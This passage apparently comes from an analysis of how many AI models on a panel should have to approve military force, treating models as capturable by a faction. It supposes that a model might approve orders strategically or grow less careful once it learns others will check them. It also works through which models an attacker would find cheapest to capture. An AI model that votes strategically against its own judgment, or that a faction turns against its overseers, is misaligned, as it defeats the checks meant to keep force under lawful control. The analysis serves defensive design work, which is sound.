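If models are captured independently, raising the threshold from four to five makes captured models about 15 times less likely to be able to force an authorization and about nine times more likely to be able to block one. If all the models can also be captured together, the same change cuts the risk of a forced authorization only from 1.27 to 1.02 percent, because no threshold protects a panel whose members have all been captured.

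The designer would do better to keep the threshold at four and halve the chance of joint capture. Both risks would then be 0.77 percent. Moving some of the models to a different host or contractor might therefore protect the parliament more than a fifth approval would.

### Weighing a wrongful attack against a failed defense

To choose between thresholds, the designer has to compare the two harms. Let W be the expected harm if every wrongful order passed, which depends on how often such orders arise and how much damage each would do. Let R be the expected harm if every proper order failed. The *expected loss* is then:

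W × (chance of forcing) + R × (chance of blocking)

The best threshold minimizes expected loss. If each model is captured independently with probability p, raising the threshold from k to k + 1 is worthwhile when W/R is greater than ((1 − p)/p)^(2k − n), where n is the number of models, W is the harm threatened by wrongful orders, and R is the harm threatened by failed ones. With seven models and a p of 0.1, going from four to five is worthwhile only if W is more than 9 times R, and going from five to six only if W is more than 729 times R.

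Joint capture of the whole panel does not change these figures, because it adds the same loss at every threshold. They do depend on p, each model's chance of capture. If p is 20 percent, a threshold of five is better than four once the ratio exceeds 4, and six is better than five once it exceeds 64.

Economists have studied the same problem in committees whose members make errors rather than being captured. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives a general rule for a committee that chooses between two options. In a simple case, the members err independently and each is right nine times in ten. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the order is lawful by nine, and each refusal divides them by nine. Five approvals and two refusals therefore multiply the odds by 9³, or 729. The committee should approve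 when the odds are high enough to justify the harm of a mistake.

An example from deVadoss and Artzt shows how much the harms matter. Four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. If the modules were independent, each were right nine times in ten, and bags and people were equally common, the odds in favor of a bag would be 729 to one. The car should still brake if hitting a person is more than 729 times as bad as stopping for a bag. But if any one module can stop the car, a faulty one can stop it at any time.

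When the models differ in accuracy, the best rule gives more weight to the more accurate ones. A model that is right 99 percent of the time would get about twice the weight of one that is right 90 percent of the time. This makes sense for honest errors, but it also means that a faction would gain about twice as much voting weight by capturing the more accurate model.

### When the faction chooses its targets

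These calculations assume that models are captured at random. A faction will instead target the k models that are easiest to capture if it wants to force an order, or the n − k + 1 easiest if it wants to block one.

Suppose two of the seven models would cost $10 million each to capture, one $20 million, one $40 million, and the other three $80 million each. With a threshold of five, an attacker would have to pay at least $160 million to force an order and $40 million to block one. Raising the threshold to six increases the cost of forcing an order to $240 million but cuts the cost of blocking one to $20 million.

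If the designer instead replaces one of the two cheapest models with one that costs $80 million to capture, and keeps the threshold at five, forcing costs $230 million and blocking costs $70 million. This protects against forcing almost as well as requiring a sixth approval would, and it also makes blocking harder. Making the most secure models more secure would achieve nothing, because the faction would not attack them anyway. A method that works on one model may also work on the next, so the true total could be much lower than the sum of the separate costs.

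Cost alone may not deter people who hope to win control of a state, and the risk of discovery may deter them more. If each capture has a 20 percent chance of exposing the plot, a faction has a 33 percent chance of capturing five models undetected, and a 26 percent chance of capturing six. Its chance of capturing the three it needs to block a threshold of five is 51 percent. An audit that makes each capture more likely to be discovered therefore helps against attempts both to authorize force and to block it, whereas a higher threshold helps only against the first.

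### Is unanimity the safest rule for an attack?

Requiring every model to approve an attack may be less cautious than it seems. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modeled jurors who vote strategically and found that requiring a unanimous verdict may lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty.

A strategic juror considers only the situations in which their own vote would change the verdict. Under unanimity, a vote to acquit matters only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror with doubts may conclude that so many others are unlikely to be wrong, and vote to convict too. If several jurors reason this way, the unanimous verdict hides their doubts.

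The same logic could apply to seven models that are each right nine times in ten, if lawful and unlawful orders are equally common. Under a unanimity rule, a model that thinks an order unlawful can change the result only if the other six approve. If it assumes that they voted on their own judgments, the odds that the order is lawful are 59,049 to one, even after counting its own contrary judgment, so a strategic model would approve.

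With a threshold of five, a doubtful model's vote matters only when four of the others approve and two refuse. Its own doubt makes the count four to three, so the odds that approval is correct are only nine to one. If a wrongful approval is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the model should refuse, and five is a better threshold than four. Choosing the threshold according to these harms therefore removes the reason to vote strategically, provided that the models weigh the harms as the designer does.

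Feddersen and Pesendorfer's assumption may not fit AI models. A model can be asked whether an order is lawful without being told how many others are voting or what the threshold is. But it might guess that it belongs to a panel, or find a public description of the rule, and become less careful because others will check the order. Designers can test for this by giving a model the same orders with and without information about the panel. They should also ask it only whether the order is lawful, and leave the threshold out of its instructions.

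Real juries can talk and can fail to reach a verdict. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the analysis and identifies conditions under which jurors vote sincerely and unanimity produces the fewest errors. A panel that refers a failed vote to a court resembles a jury that can end in a mistrial. This similarity weakens the strategic-voting objection to unanimity, but one captured model could still send every order to the court.

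Even when every model votes honestly, a unanimity rule needs justification. In *A Note on the Possible Advantage of Size Flexibility in Committees*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan restate the known result that simple majority outperforms unanimity for a fixed number of equally competent members. They find that unanimity might do better if the committee's size varies. A weapons panel should keep its threshold fixed when models drop out, so it has little use for that exception.

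### When everyone agrees

Complete agreement may be a warning sign. The Sanhedrin, the capital court described in the Talmud, acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. Dewan explains this rule in *When Consensus Acquits* as a defense against capture. Someone who controls the whole court can order a unanimous conviction, while a dissenting vote suggests that the judges were free to disagree.

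Dewan's formula shows that a unanimous vote by a panel of seven can be weaker evidence that an order is lawful than a split vote. Suppose each uncaptured model is right nine times in ten, and there is a 1 percent chance that a faction controls the whole panel and makes it approve everything. Five approvals and two refusals multiply the odds that the order is lawful by 729. Seven approvals multiply them by only about 48, because a captured panel would also approve unanimously.

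This doesn't mean the gate should reject orders that the models approve unanimously. Dewan's rule works only if dissent is hard to fake, and a faction that controls seven models can easily tell one of them to refuse. The rule would also reject many clear and lawful orders, since seven honest models with this accuracy would unanimously approve almost half of all lawful orders. Unanimity might still be a reason for investigators to examine an attack order, especially if the models usually disagree about similar ones.

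The court's other rules offer a better precedent because they based the threshold on which mistake would be worse. The court could acquit by a majority of one but needed a majority of two to convict, and it used more judges for more serious charges. In disputes over money, a majority of one was enough for either side.

### Different thresholds for different orders

The table applies this principle to seven models at one gate, using illustrative numbers. The last column follows the earlier rule that stopping an action takes n − k + 1 approvals.

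| Order | If too few models approve | Approvals to start | Captured models needed to block | Approvals to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down incoming missiles | The missiles arrive | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attack a target abroad | The target survives for now | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Use force against people at home | Police and soldiers must respond without the drones | 6, plus a court's signature | 2, or the court | 2, or the court |

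Missile defense can have a low threshold because a refusal may be fatal and the gate can limit the order to interceptors that hit only objects in the air. An attack abroad can usually wait for better evidence, so it needs more approvals. Force at home needs the most approvals because a coup requires it and a state normally has human police who can act instead. The court must also sign, so even a faction that controlled all seven models could not start such an action alone.

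But defending the parliament also means using force at home, so under the last rule two captured models could stop the drones from protecting it. A separate order to guard the building might need only four approvals, so that three captured models could neither force nor block it. The gate would have to keep the drones within a fixed perimeter and limit their weapons. Even then, a faction that captured four models could turn the drones on the legislators inside, so the lower threshold makes sense only if failing to defend the parliament is about as dangerous as having its guard corrupted.

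If an action can continue only while the models keep renewing their approval, a deadlock ends it. This rule suits attacks and the domestic use of force, but is less suitable for missile defense because jamming the communications link for a few seconds could switch off the interceptors.

### How many developers are available?

The number of independent developers supplying models limits every choice of k. Under the rule n ≥ 3f + 1, four developers with one model each can withstand the capture of one model, and seven are needed to withstand the capture of two. Adding a fifth or sixth developer can still help the group tolerate some honest errors. The table gives the largest f for each number of developers. The last two columns allow for one wrongful approval and one failure to approve by uncaptured models.

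| Independent developers | One gate, no errors | Separate counters, no errors | One gate, with errors | Separate counters, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform had models from three developers at the end of August 2026. Three are enough to withstand one capture if a single sound gate counts the votes and the models make no errors, but four are needed if weapons count votes separately.

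Filling the remaining seats with weaker models does not help. A single gate needs n > 2f + e + u, and a new model that might either wrongly approve or wrongly refuse an order adds one to n but two to e + u, which leaves the panel worse off. A model that errs in only one direction adds one to each side, so the panel gains nothing. When good independent models are scarce, a sound central gate or an additional human signature may help more than another seat.

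### Should deadlock mean no force?

One view is that a divided panel should never authorize force. A state can often recover from a delay by replacing the faulty models and voting again, but it cannot undo a massacre. Neu and colleagues make a similar argument about payments. Liveness fails only if a transaction never goes through, and people can restore liveness from outside the system, but a single conflicting decision is a safety failure.

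In *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) built a protocol that returns no answer rather than a wrong one when participants choose among several options. In one of their examples, seven honest participants cast three votes for one option, two for another, and one each for two more. Three Byzantine participants then vote for the second option, which wins five to three. Xu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee the honest participants' first choice unless its lead among them is greater than the number of faulty participants the system must withstand. A panel choosing among orders to guard, clear or evacuate a building would therefore sometimes have to choose none of them.

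The opposing view is that a state must be able to defend itself, and that doing nothing is also a decision. A lawful government may have only an hour before soldiers reach the legislature. Replacing the faulty models the next day would restore the panel's liveness, but the plotters may have taken power by then. The plotters also choose when to strike, so they can time the deadlock for the worst moment. The Minuteman designers set such a low threshold because they, too, feared being unable to fire.

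A fallback could reconcile the two views. If the panel deadlocks, four of five named officials, such as the speaker and the chief justice, might order the drones to guard the parliament. The faction would then have to obstruct both the models and the officials to block the defense. But it could force a launch by controlling either group, since with four officials it could cause a deadlock and use the fallback. The gate should therefore restrict the fallback to guarding, and the officials should not all owe their posts to the same leader.

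The better default depends on what other forces the state can use. If crewed aircraft and loyal soldiers can protect the legislature, leaving the drones idle does limited harm, and a high threshold with no force on deadlock is better. As automated weapons replace those forces, R grows and the best threshold falls toward a bare majority, which makes a wrongful attack easier to force. Keeping some human forces outside the panel's control lets a state require more approvals without leaving itself defenseless.
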